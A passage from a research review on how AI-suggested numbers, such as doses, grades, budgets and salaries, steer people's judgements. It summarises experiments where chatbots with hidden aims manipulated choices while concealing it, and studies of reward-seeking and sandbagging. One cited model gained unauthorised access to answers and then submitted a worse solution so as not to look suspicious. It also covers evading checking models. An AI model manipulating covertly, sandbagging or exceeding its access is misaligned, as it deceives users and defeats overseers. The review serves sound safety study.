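The teachers' answers to later questions suggest that a strict AI seemed more competent to them than a lenient one. Because they answered these questions after grading, their grades might have influenced their opinions of the AI, rather than the reverse. If their opinions did influence their grades, an AI system could lower grades more easily than raise them. The effect on doses or budgets is harder to predict, because either a high or a low number might look like the careful choice.

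Goulas and colleagues argue that experts who miss visible errors are even less likely to notice subtle ones. That is plausible, but noticing an error is different from being influenced by it. A teacher may always accept an AI's grade of 7 when the fair grade is 8, so the student loses 1 point. If the teacher corrects only half of a 3-point error, the student loses 1.5 points. Only an experiment with errors of several sizes could show whether small or large errors do more harm in total.

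Research on risk scores in criminal justice shows how a test of accuracy can miss an AI's influence on people's judgements. In the first of two experiments, 225 online workers read descriptions of 40 defendants and predicted who would commit another crime within two years. Some also saw each defendant's score from COMPAS, a risk-assessment program that many American courts use. The workers were right 54.2 per cent of the time without the scores, 51.0 per cent with them, and 53.5 per cent when the scores came with a warning about possible racial bias. Neither group that saw the scores differed significantly in accuracy from the group that didn't.

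In the second experiment, the researchers subtracted 3 points from each defendant's score for one group of workers and added 3 points for the other, keeping all scores between 0 and 10. Workers who saw the lower scores gave the defendants an average risk rating of 3.88, and those who saw the higher scores gave the same defendants 5.96, a difference of about 2 points on a ten-point scale.

The researchers report an average anchoring index of about 57 per cent, but the group averages suggest that it may have been lower. The groups' average ratings were 2.08 points apart, so the index would be only 35 per cent if every pair of scores had been 6 points apart. The limits at 0 and 10 brought some pairs closer together, which raises the index, but the average gap would have to be less than 4 points for it to reach 57 per cent.

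A shift of 3 points would not look absurd to someone who knew only a defendant's age, charge and criminal record. This makes the experiment more relevant to steering than a test with extreme scores. But the participants were online workers whose answers did not affect anyone's freedom, and a judge would know more about each case. The second experiment also had no comparison group that saw the original scores.

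An experiment on credit ratings provides some evidence on how the gap between a person's rating and an AI's affects each stage of the person's response. In Lee, Woo and colleagues' *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, 257 business students rated the creditworthiness of 30 companies on a 20-category scale. After each rating, they saw the AI's rating and decided whether to accept its advice. They could change their own rating only if they accepted.

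The students accepted the advice about a third of the time. Each additional category between their rating and the AI's raised the chance of acceptance by about 6.6 percentage points. However, those who accepted the advice moved a smaller share of the distance when the gap was larger. Fu and Hanaki's students showed the same pattern. The pharmacists, in contrast, were reluctant to accept distant doses. The students may have differed because they had less experience to help them recognise that a distant number was wrong.

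Lee and colleagues also gave some students each company's rating from the previous year. The gap between students' first ratings and the AI's shrank over successive tasks among those who did not have the earlier rating, which suggests they were learning to rate companies as the AI did. It did not shrink in this way among those who had it. A figure such as the previous year's rating may therefore help people keep their own judgement, provided that it did not come from the same AI system.

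### The missing experiment

No study seems to have given professionals AI numbers with progressively larger errors and measured how much of each error reached their final numbers. Pálfi and colleagues came closest by observing many different gaps between the advice and people's initial estimates, but they did not set the gaps or add errors to the calculator's output.

Most studies of AI measurements test whether the AI helps. In *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Bone Age Assessment to Improve the Accuracy and Consistency*, for example, specialists estimated bone age from X-rays of 316 children and were more accurate and consistent with an AI's assistance. This result is useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the system, but it doesn't show what the specialists would do if the AI added three months to every child's bone age. The insulin and heart studies don't show how people would respond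 to such a shift either.

Some researchers do give people wrong numbers on purpose, but their experiments can't isolate a small shift in judgement. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors assessed breast images with numerical risk estimates from a language model, some of them deliberately misleading. The misleading estimates came with a written interpretation, so a trainee could follow the words and ignore the number. The researchers also grouped the trainees' answers into benign, intermediate and malignant, so they would miss an assessment that became slightly more pessimistic but stayed in the same group.

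A direct test could use a simulated ward like the one Festor and colleagues used. Doctors would write down a first dose for each patient, then see an AI's dose randomly set at 0, 5, 10, 20 or 40 per cent above the system's original recommendation. The researchers would compare the average final dose at each error level with the average at zero error. If doctors gave 2 per cent more after a 5 per cent error and 4 per cent more after a 10 per cent error, they would be passing on a constant 40 per cent of the bias. If small errors made no difference, or if the extra dose stopped growing once the error reached 10 per cent, the bias would affect final doses less than the simple averaging rule implies.

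The experiment would need some AI suggestions that were too high and some that were too low, because the teachers may have treated harsh and lenient grades differently. Independent reviewers would also need to check the final doses without knowing which suggestion each doctor had seen. Their queries would show where the plausible range ends, and the doses within that range would show how much of the suggestions' bias the doctors had adopted.

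## Experiments with AI advisers that have a hidden aim

In some experiments, researchers gave an AI system a goal, such as selling a particular product, and let it decide how to influence people, whereas the researchers who added 3 points to defendants' COMPAS scores chose the error themselves. The people the AI advised usually didn't know about its goal. Most of the experiments that gave an AI a goal measured choices or opinions, but in the one closest to numerical steering, people set a budget.

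### Dividing a city's money

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a city's mayor. Each divided the city's remaining funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, discussed the split with a chatbot, and then made a final allocation. The researchers randomly gave each person a liberal chatbot, a conservative one, or a neutral one as a control. All three ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old.

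Each party's budgets changed most when the chatbot opposed that party's usual views. The table gives the average changes, in percentage points of the budget, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Area | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 (−9.0 to −2.4) | +5.0 (2.6 to 7.4) |
| Welfare | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.8) | +3.4 (1.7 to 5.2) |
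| Public safety | +3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) | −6.6 (−9.3 to −3.9) |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 (3.0 to 8.0) | −1.8 (−4.4 to 0.7) |

In both groups, about 8.4 per cent of the budget moved from one pair of areas to the other, which would be $8.4 million of a $100 million budget.

The chatbot's lean may not explain all of these changes, because people may also revise their first split after talking to a neutral chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, the Democrats' changes were statistically significant in two of the four areas, education and veterans' services. The Republicans' changes were significant only for education and public safety.

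A neutral chatbot is also an imperfect benchmark. In a separate task on little-known political topics, the neutral chatbot unexpectedly moved participants from both parties towards the liberal side on topics that liberals tend to support. The liberal chatbot had no further effect on those topics, so comparing the two chatbots would have missed the influence they shared.

No reviewer judged the final budgets, but the changes were modest compared with ordinary political differences. When testing their chatbots, Fisher and colleagues used a sample conservative budget that gave 35 per cent each to public safety and veterans and 15 per cent each to education and welfare. Their sample liberal budget reversed these shares. The two budgets differ by 20 points in every area, so a change of 5 or 6 points is a little over a quarter of that gap. Someone who saw only the final budget would probably think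 it reflected the mayor's own politics.

The biased chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different considerations. The conservative chatbot talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about a more equitable society. Almost half of the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the split. The results don't separate the effect of any figures the chatbot suggested from the effect of its arguments, so they can't be used to calculate a weight of advice.

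Of the people with a biased chatbot, 54 per cent said afterwards that it was likely or definitely biased, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Those who recognised the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't, though the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. People who said they knew more about AI than most were less affected in a few comparisons. But for the budget, only two of these differences came close to statistical significance, and people who know about AI may differ from others in many ways.

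### Worse funds and worse products

Fisher and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbots left anyone worse off, because a political budget has no correct answer. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) studied a choice with a correct answer. Participants first decided how much to invest in each period, then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9 per cent of the final value. The other charged 6 units per purchase and 3 per cent of the final value.

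Which fund is better depends only on the amount invested. Before any growth, someone investing 100 units would keep (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18 units in the first fund and (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18 in the second. The first fund therefore pays 2.2 per cent less, however the index performs. The experiment measured a choice of fund rather than a numerical estimate, but choosing the worse fund would cost this investor about as much as a small numerical error.

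Among 300 people who received no advice, 63.7 per cent chose the better fund. The share rose to 87.2 per cent when a chatbot promoted the better fund and fell to 34.4 per cent when it promoted the worse one. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which had identified the better fund in 99 per cent of test cases when asked neutrally, so it could usually have identified the better fund even when it was promoting the worse one. Short conversations were enough to influence people, who most often sent only one message.

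Being able to choose well without advice did little to protect people from the chatbot's influence. Among people who had invested enough for the second fund to be better, 87.7 per cent chose correctly without advice, but only 48.4 per cent did so when the chatbot promoted the other fund. Some of those who chose correctly without advice may not have understood the problem, because picking the lower percentage fee gives the right answer for large investments. People found the better fund more easily when its advantage was larger, which suggests that small losses are harder to spot.

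Human advisers who earned a commission had a similar but weaker effect. When they promoted the worse fund, 48.8 per cent of investors advised by amateurs still chose the better one, as did 38.4 per cent of those advised by finance professionals. The figure across both versions of the chatbot was 34.8 per cent, not significantly different from the result for professionals.

The questionnaire asked investors how satisfied they were with the advice, but not whether they were suspicious of it. Investors whose chatbot promoted the worse fund rated the advice 3.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.08 among those whose chatbot promoted the better fund. A bank that monitored only customer satisfaction would have little warning that its chatbot was giving bad advice.

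Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, measured both choices and ratings. Their 233 participants considered imaginary purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They rated the options before and after talking to an AI agent that had a hidden aim or, in the control group, just tried to help. In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 61 per cent of cases with a manipulative agent and 28 per cent with the control agent (the paper's abstract gives 62 and 36 per cent). In the emotional scenarios, they did so in 42 and 13 per cent of cases.

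People whose agent was secretly promoting an option also rated that option 0.34 to 0.68 standard deviations higher after the conversation than people with the neutral agent did. These ratings are numbers, but they express preferences, so they have no correct value to measure errors against.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India (*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 2026). In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary sum (£1,000 in the UK) between a stable fund and a risky one. They discussed the decision with a model that had been secretly instructed to favour one of the funds, and then divided the money again.

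The model strengthened or reversed people's preferences more often than the control did, and made people more willing to put a small bonus into their chosen split. The effects were weaker in studies of public policy and weakest in health. But people in the control group read cards that also favoured one option, so these comparisons measure what a slanted conversation adds to slanted reading, not how slanted advice compares with honest advice.

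The scoring also doesn't show how many percentage points the model added to the average investment. Someone who moved from 45 to 55 per cent in the promoted fund counted as having reversed their preference, while someone who moved from 10 to 45 per cent did not. The survey covered qualities such as how knowledgeable, objective and helpful the model seemed, so the results don't directly show whether people noticed its goal.

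### Experts with two defensible options

Most of these participants were members of the public, and many were choosing between a good option and a bad one. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested experts on decisions where either answer was reasonable. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, which uses data to work out what caused an outcome. Each practitioner analysed a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to expand or end a policy. For four analytical decisions and the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The agent then made the best honest case for that option.

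The experts chose the agent's option in 86 per cent of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the agent had no influence. The study had no neutral agent, so it compared people whose agents leaned in opposite directions. Many experts gave up a position they had already taken. The agent's leans alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

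When the experts justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Experts who didn't mention the agent may still have noticed its bias, but a reviewer reading the experts' explanations would rarely have learned of it.

This experiment best fits the idea of a plausible range, because a competent reviewer could have accepted either option. It also suggests that an AI agent could change an estimate without suggesting a figure, by influencing which data an analyst leaves out. For example, leaving out the five most expensive repairs lowers the average repair cost, and the analyst may have defensible reasons for doing so.

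### Influence and suspicion

Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) reported an early test of whether a model could lead people to a wrong business decision. The most aggressive model swayed more people but also raised more suspicion, while subtler models had no statistically significant effect.

Later models have influenced people while attracting little notice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book through either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. Afterwards, participants said whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones.

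| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that displayed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

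The detection score is an average across people. Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. Only 22.3 per cent of people reported any bias when the chatbot made no effort to hide its persuasion, and 14.6 per cent did when it tried to hide it.

Concealment made the persuasion less effective as well as less noticeable. Compared with merely displaying sponsored books first, unconcealed persuasion raised the share of people choosing them by 34.4 points and the detection score by 14.3 points. Concealed persuasion raised them by 13.8 and 5.9 points, about 60 per cent less in each case. The detection score therefore rose by about the same amount per extra sponsored choice under both kinds of persuasion. If this ratio held for even gentler persuasion, a seller could make each conversation less noticeable but would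 need more conversations to gain the same number of extra sponsored choices. However, two levels of persuasion are too few to establish such a rule.

Conspicuous tactics seem to raise suspicion more than they increase influence. Sabour and colleagues gave some of their manipulative agents established psychological strategies, while others had only the hidden aim. In the financial scenarios, the two kinds of agent led people to harmful options about equally often. But 28.9 per cent of participants mentioned signs of a hidden motive when the agent had the strategies, compared with 13.2 per cent when it didn't. These comments were unprompted, so more people may have been suspicious without saying so. Most people still called the agents helpful.

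Akbulut and colleagues found a similar pattern. In their policy studies, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of its responses when the researchers told it to, and in 8.8 per cent when they gave it only a covert goal. The two sets of instructions usually led to similar changes in people's beliefs and behaviour. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in belief.

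An adviser can apparently drop its crudest tactics without losing much influence, but Salvi and colleagues' chatbots lost much of theirs when they hid that they favoured something. An adviser that gives only a number has no such tactics to drop, but it can attract less notice by choosing a smaller bias. None of these experiments measured how suspicion changes with the size of a numerical error.

People's trust in an AI is also a poor guide to whether it is misleading them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued either for or against it. Both versions changed beliefs substantially. People who talked to the AI arguing for the conspiracy found it more informative and reported more trust in AI than those who talked to the one arguing against it.

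### Telling people about the aim

Greubel and colleagues told some investors that their chatbot came from a bank and that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which fund the investor chose. This disclosure made no detectable difference. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2 per cent of these investors chose the better one, compared with 34.4 per cent of those who knew nothing about a bank.

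The investors did not know which fund would earn the bonus. The formal models suggest that a person who suspects a bias but doesn't know its direction can't simply subtract it. However, Salvi and colleagues labelled exactly which books were sponsored, and the labels and warning still didn't significantly reduce the share of people who chose sponsored books.

Experiments on opinions have found mixed effects of warnings. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs, and telling them so in advance did not detectably weaken its effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion on political issues in the UK. One of its disclosures showed people the chatbot's exact instructions before the conversation, which may have made the warning harder to ignore. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention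 helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also reports some protection, which fits the weak association with AI knowledge that Fisher and colleagues found.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Most of these experiments took place in a single session, but the concern about numerical steering is that small effects accumulate over time. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested slow influence on opinions by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, while the other two used an unmodified chatbot. One of those two groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

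The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

This is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot can easily change someone's politics by slanting its answers whenever a subject comes up. Part of the reason may be that people seldom raise a particular policy with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models shifted people's political positions when told to argue for a side, but had no detectable effect when left to answer naturally. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues more broadly that the persuasive power AI systems show in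 studies has not appeared in the real world.

These results make it seem less likely that a dosing system could gradually change what doctors believe about the right dose, but they are weaker evidence on whether it could change the doses they prescribe. A doctor might hear an argument about economic policy from a chatbot once a month, but would see the dosing system's suggestion for every patient who needed the drug. The doctor also wants a number from the system, whereas few people use a chatbot because they want to change their political views.

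AI advice can change the dose a patient receives without lastingly changing the doctor's opinion about the right dose. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36 and 42 per cent of a conversation's immediate effect on opinions remained a month later. The effect on a dose doesn't depend on this persistence, because the dose acts on the patient when the doctor gives it. If a doctor follows the system's suggestion and gives 104 units instead of 100, the patient receives 4 extra units even if the doctor has forgotten the suggestion by the evening. A doctor who did this for 20 patients a day would give 3,200 extra units over eight five-day weeks.

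Costello and colleagues found that correcting the AI's claims afterwards reversed its effect on conspiracy beliefs. However, correcting doctors' beliefs about a dosing system would not undo the doses they have already given. If an institution discovers the problem in budgets or grades, it can still revise them for a while.

### Arguments and bare numbers

In most of these experiments, the AI could answer objections and choose which facts to mention, and the facts seem to matter a great deal. *Just the Facts* found that an AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments was much less effective than the other versions. An AI that provided relevant facts and counterarguments but was not told to persuade was about as effective as the standard version. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, attribute AI's advantage over skilled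 human persuaders to how quickly it supplies large amounts of information. When they restricted the AI to human speed and message length, coached human experts could match it.

An order form that shows only "110" gives a doctor no facts or arguments, so it might move them much less than a conversation would. But Choi and colleagues found that adding a short rationale to investment advice made no detectable difference to how far people moved towards it. Reasons may matter less when people want a figure than when someone is trying to change their beliefs. A bare number also gives the doctor no argument to criticise. None of these experiments compared the same biased number with and without a conversation, so they can't show which effect is stronger.

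A safeguard that works against persuasion might fail for numerical advice. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, instructing the model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies. Fact-checkers can test claims about a conspiracy against public evidence. A system that estimates 100 units but presents 110 as its best estimate is also making a false statement, but checking it would require knowing the system's actual estimate.

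The measures of suspicion don't transfer easily either. They record whether the person receiving the advice noticed something odd, usually after a conversation with many possible clues. A hospital's reviewer would see a list of doses and might never read the advice. The experiment with causal-inference experts suggests that such a reviewer might learn little from the experts' explanations, but no independent reviewers tried to find the agent's influence.

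In all these experiments, the researchers decided what the AI should favour. The budget study, for example, shows that people follow a chatbot told to be conservative, but it doesn't show how a model would divide the money if nobody told it what to favour.

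## Tests of the numbers that AI models give

Researchers have also asked models for numbers without telling them what to favour, and the answers often still leaned in one direction. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 divide the national social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. Newer models have since overtaken all four. Each prompt gave the size of the budget and the country's main problems, and each model answered six times per country.

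On average, the models gave pensions 15.3 per cent of the Spanish budget and 14.1 per cent of the German one. European countries spend about 40 to 45 per cent of their social budgets on pensions. In Spain, the models gave housing about 8.7 per cent, compared with around 2 per cent in reality.

Part of this gap comes from the benchmark. The real figures cover pensions, health, family, unemployment, disability and housing, which together take up nearly the whole budget. The models also had to fund education, justice, the environment and other areas, so they could not have matched those shares. Across the five areas that appear in both lists, pensions received about 25 per cent of the models' money and 49 per cent of real spending. The models therefore gave pensions about half their real share, rather than a third.

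Real spending is also not a correct answer, because it reflects decades of promises to pensioners and an expert proposing a new budget might reasonably change it. The prompts mentioned housing problems in both countries and youth unemployment in Spain, which may have led the models to allocate more to housing and jobs. The researchers think the models mirror the topics that dominate public debate, but their experiment can't distinguish that explanation from the effect of the prompts.

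The differences between the models don't depend on the benchmark. Claude gave Spanish pensions 25.6 per cent and GPT-4o 7.9 per cent, a difference of about $69 billion in a budget of $390 billion. The standard deviation was only 0.76 points across Claude's six answers and 2.35 points for GPT-4o, so random variation doesn't explain the gap. But any budget official would query a pension share of 8 per cent, so a bias this large falls well outside the plausible range.

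### Salary advice that changes with the user

Researchers can test salary advice without an agreed correct answer by changing only the user's identity and comparing the results. In Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, a simulated user asked four models what salary to request for a job in Denver and mentioned their sex, ethnicity or migrant status. The models often suggested lower salaries for women, people of colour and refugees. Of 400 comparisons between identities, 111 showed statistically significant differences, whereas chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual threshold.

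When the researchers gave the models the same kinds of identity for a multiple-choice knowledge test, only 5 of 720 comparisons were significant. A model can therefore seem fair on questions with right answers and still show bias in its judgements.

Newer models show a similar gap. For *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 80,000 queries to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The candidates had the same qualifications, and only first names and pronouns indicated their sex. All four models recommended higher salaries for men, with gaps ranging from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude.

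The models also suggested wider negotiating ranges for men. Claude's ranges were on average $60,596 wide for men and $53,704 wide for women. A model that gives a range along with its figure may influence which salaries the user considers plausible.

The salary gaps were 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen answer for a man would be higher than one for a woman 54 to 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent without bias. A single user would be unlikely to notice the gap.

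Born and colleagues also had the models rank 25 employment terms by importance. The models ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and share options and relocation assistance higher for men. These differences correlated strongly with how much 500 American adults associated each term with caregivers or breadwinners. This suggests that the models learned an unintended bias from human writing, rather than having an aim of their own.

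*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found the opposite result for sex. The two models it tested recommended higher salaries for women than for men. They also recommended lower salaries for non-White users. The differences were apparently no more than a few hundred dollars. The researchers placed a real person's earlier chatbot conversation before each salary question, and that conversation was the model's only information about the person.

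One of those models was an earlier version of the Llama model that favoured men in Born and colleagues' audit. The change of version or differences in what men and women had talked about might explain the reversal. But the direction of a bias may also depend on how the model learns about the user. If so, an auditor who tested a model with names could get the direction wrong for real conversations.

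Comparing otherwise identical users also doesn't show whether a model suggests too much for men or too little for women, and it would miss a bias that affects everyone equally. For example, a dosing system that added 10 units for every patient would pass any test that changed only the patient's name.

### Why disagreement doesn't identify the biased model

Comparing models with each other does not solve this problem, because it shows only their relative positions. In *Large Language Models as Examinees and Graders*, Huang, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) had six models answer three cases in the style of an oral exam for surgeons. The same six models and three senior surgeons then graded every answer from 0 to 3.

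The researchers measured leniency as a grader's average grade minus the overall average of 2.51. Among the models, Gemini 3 Pro was the most lenient at +0.15 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the strictest at −0.18. The surgeons ranged from +0.21 to −0.29.

Claude's average was 2.33 and Gemini's was 2.67, so how accurate each was depends on the average the answers deserved. If all nine graders had been too generous by the same amount, their leniency figures would not show it. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, since all four models in the 2026 salary audit were biased in the same direction.

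Each grader gave only 18 grades, so differences in leniency this small could easily be due to chance. They accounted for 5.6 per cent of the variation in grades, while disagreement about which examinees had done better accounted for 36 per cent. Adding 0.18 to each of Claude's grades would bring its average into line with the panel's, but most of its disagreements with the other graders would remain.

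### Using one model to check another

A number in a model's input can pull the model's answer towards it, much as anchors influence people. This could affect a second model that a hospital uses to flag suspicious numbers from the first.

In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on 100 questions. For 60 of them, the model first judged whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, such as 2,500 for the number of fjords in Norway, and then gave an estimate. For the other 40, the prompt began with an irrelevant number, such as a slot machine result before a question about a pelican's weight.

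Anchors clearly affected the answers to between 22 and 61 per cent of questions, depending on the model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were affected least, at 22 per cent for Qwen3 and 25 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Both were fairly resistant to irrelevant numbers, but when they first compared the anchor with the answer, it affected about a third of questions. A model has to make that kind of comparison when it checks another model's figure.

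These percentages depend on how the researchers defined a clear effect. For the comparison questions, they required a statistically significant difference and an anchoring index above 0.4, so weaker effects did not count. The index ignored direction, so answers that moved away from the anchor could count.

Anchors have less effect when a model is confident. In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) gave six small models questions with nine possible answers and measured the probability each model gave each answer. They then put an irrelevant number before the question and measured again. If a model had given one answer a high probability the first time, the number changed its probabilities less, whether or not that answer was close to the truth. A model used to check a figure may therefore stick to its own answer because it is confident,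 even if that answer is wrong.

This link between confidence and resistance was stronger after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The link suggests that a model used as a checker, like a person, would be easiest to influence when it is unsure of the right number.

High anchors also had more effect than low ones. In models trained to follow instructions, answers moved towards a high anchor in 78 to 86 per cent of cases, but towards a low anchor in only 50 to 64 per cent (chance would produce 50 per cent). If larger models behave similarly, a model used to check numbers would be worse at catching those that are too high than those that are too low.

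The effect can also be small. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, adapted the experiment in which lawyers threw dice before sentencing a shoplifter. They tested Jev, a specialised model that assigns probabilities to fixed options instead of writing text. After reading an irrelevant dice total, Jev assigned probabilities to sentences of between 3 and 9 months, and the researchers used these probabilities to calculate an implied average sentence.

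The implied sentence was 6.34 months after a total of 2 and 6.81 months after a total of 12, though it dipped between 2 and 4. The anchoring index is (6.81 − 6.34) / (12 − 2), or about 0.05. For totals of 3 and 9, the numbers the lawyers had thrown, Jev's sentences differed by 0.30 months and the lawyers' by 2.53. But unlike a dice total, another model's figure usually contains some information about the right answer, so it would make more sense for a checking model to move towards it.

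A checking model should therefore make its own estimate before it sees the first model's number. Suppose the first model suggests a dose of 110 units, the checking model would independently estimate 100, and the hospital flags any gap of more than 8 units. If the checking model hasn't seen the suggestion, it finds a gap of 10 and flags the dose. If it sees the suggestion first and its estimate moves 30 per cent of the way towards 110, it estimates 103, finds a gap of 7 and doesn't flag the dose. The 30 per cent is close to the average anchoring indices on the comparison questions, which were 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.34 for GPT-4o.

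Asking a model to reconsider its answer may not reduce anchoring. When Huang, Bie and colleagues gave two small models an extra turn to improve their answers, the share of anchored questions rose from 34.7 to 38.4 per cent in one and from 40 to 48 per cent in the other. Having the models set a standard for their reasoning before they answered lowered the share to 24.7 per cent in the first model but barely changed it in the second.

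An independent estimate is also difficult to obtain because the patient's file may contain yesterday's dose, which the first model might have suggested. The hospital would need to remove such numbers or accept that they could anchor the checking model.

Even a model that has seen none of these numbers can share the first model's bias. Using a different company's model may not prevent this, since models from four companies all recommended higher salaries for men. If the same model is used twice, it may also favour its own answers. In the surgical exam, five of the six models graded their own answers higher than the other models did, although this difference was not statistically significant.

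### Whether a model would shift numbers for its own aim

The budget, salary and grading studies found no sign that a model was pursuing an aim of its own. Researchers studying models' aims have mostly looked at other kinds of behaviour.

One possible aim for a model is to get high scores from the grader, the automated process that evaluates its answers during training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns high scores. A model that pursues high scores behaves exactly like one that follows its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards what they intended.

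Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found a way to distinguish these two kinds of model (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task, and the other learned that its grader rewarded honesty. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

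The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. As training went on, the model's behaviour came to depend more on what it had learned about the grader. These versions had no safety training, so the result doesn't show how often a released model would behave this way.

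The study tested coding style and honesty, not numerical advice. If the same tendency extends to numbers, a dosing system might suggest whatever dose it expects its grader to prefer. Researchers could test this by teaching one copy of a model that the grader favours high doses and another copy that the grader favours low doses, then comparing their suggestions for the same patients.

Højmark and colleagues also mention a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to a task's answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

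AI companies also publish assessments of the risk that their models are misaligned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low, partly because the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The listed threat that most resembles numerical steering is "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from diffuse sandbagging likely to be mitigated.

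That conclusion covers use of the models inside Anthropic. A hospital's dosing system would be external use, which the report describes as less likely to cause a catastrophe. But doses a few per cent too high could seriously harm some patients without the harm counting as catastrophic.

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

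The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They did not test numerical advice.

Limited capabilities may be less reassuring for numerical steering than for the catastrophes that METR considered, because adding a few units to an estimate is easy. The language models in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' experiment did so when the payoff rule rewarded it. It is harder to keep a bias small and consistent across thousands of separate conversations without revealing it in written reasoning, and none of these studies measured how well current models can do that.

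## Records of deployed systems that suggest numbers

In most experiments on advice, the final number has no lasting consequences. Records of systems in daily use cover real sales, rents and investigations, but the influence of a suggestion is harder to isolate in them. For example, a large house gets a high automatic valuation and sells for a high price, so the two would be correlated even if nobody had read the valuation. Researchers therefore look for cases in which the suggestion changed while the facts behind it stayed the same.

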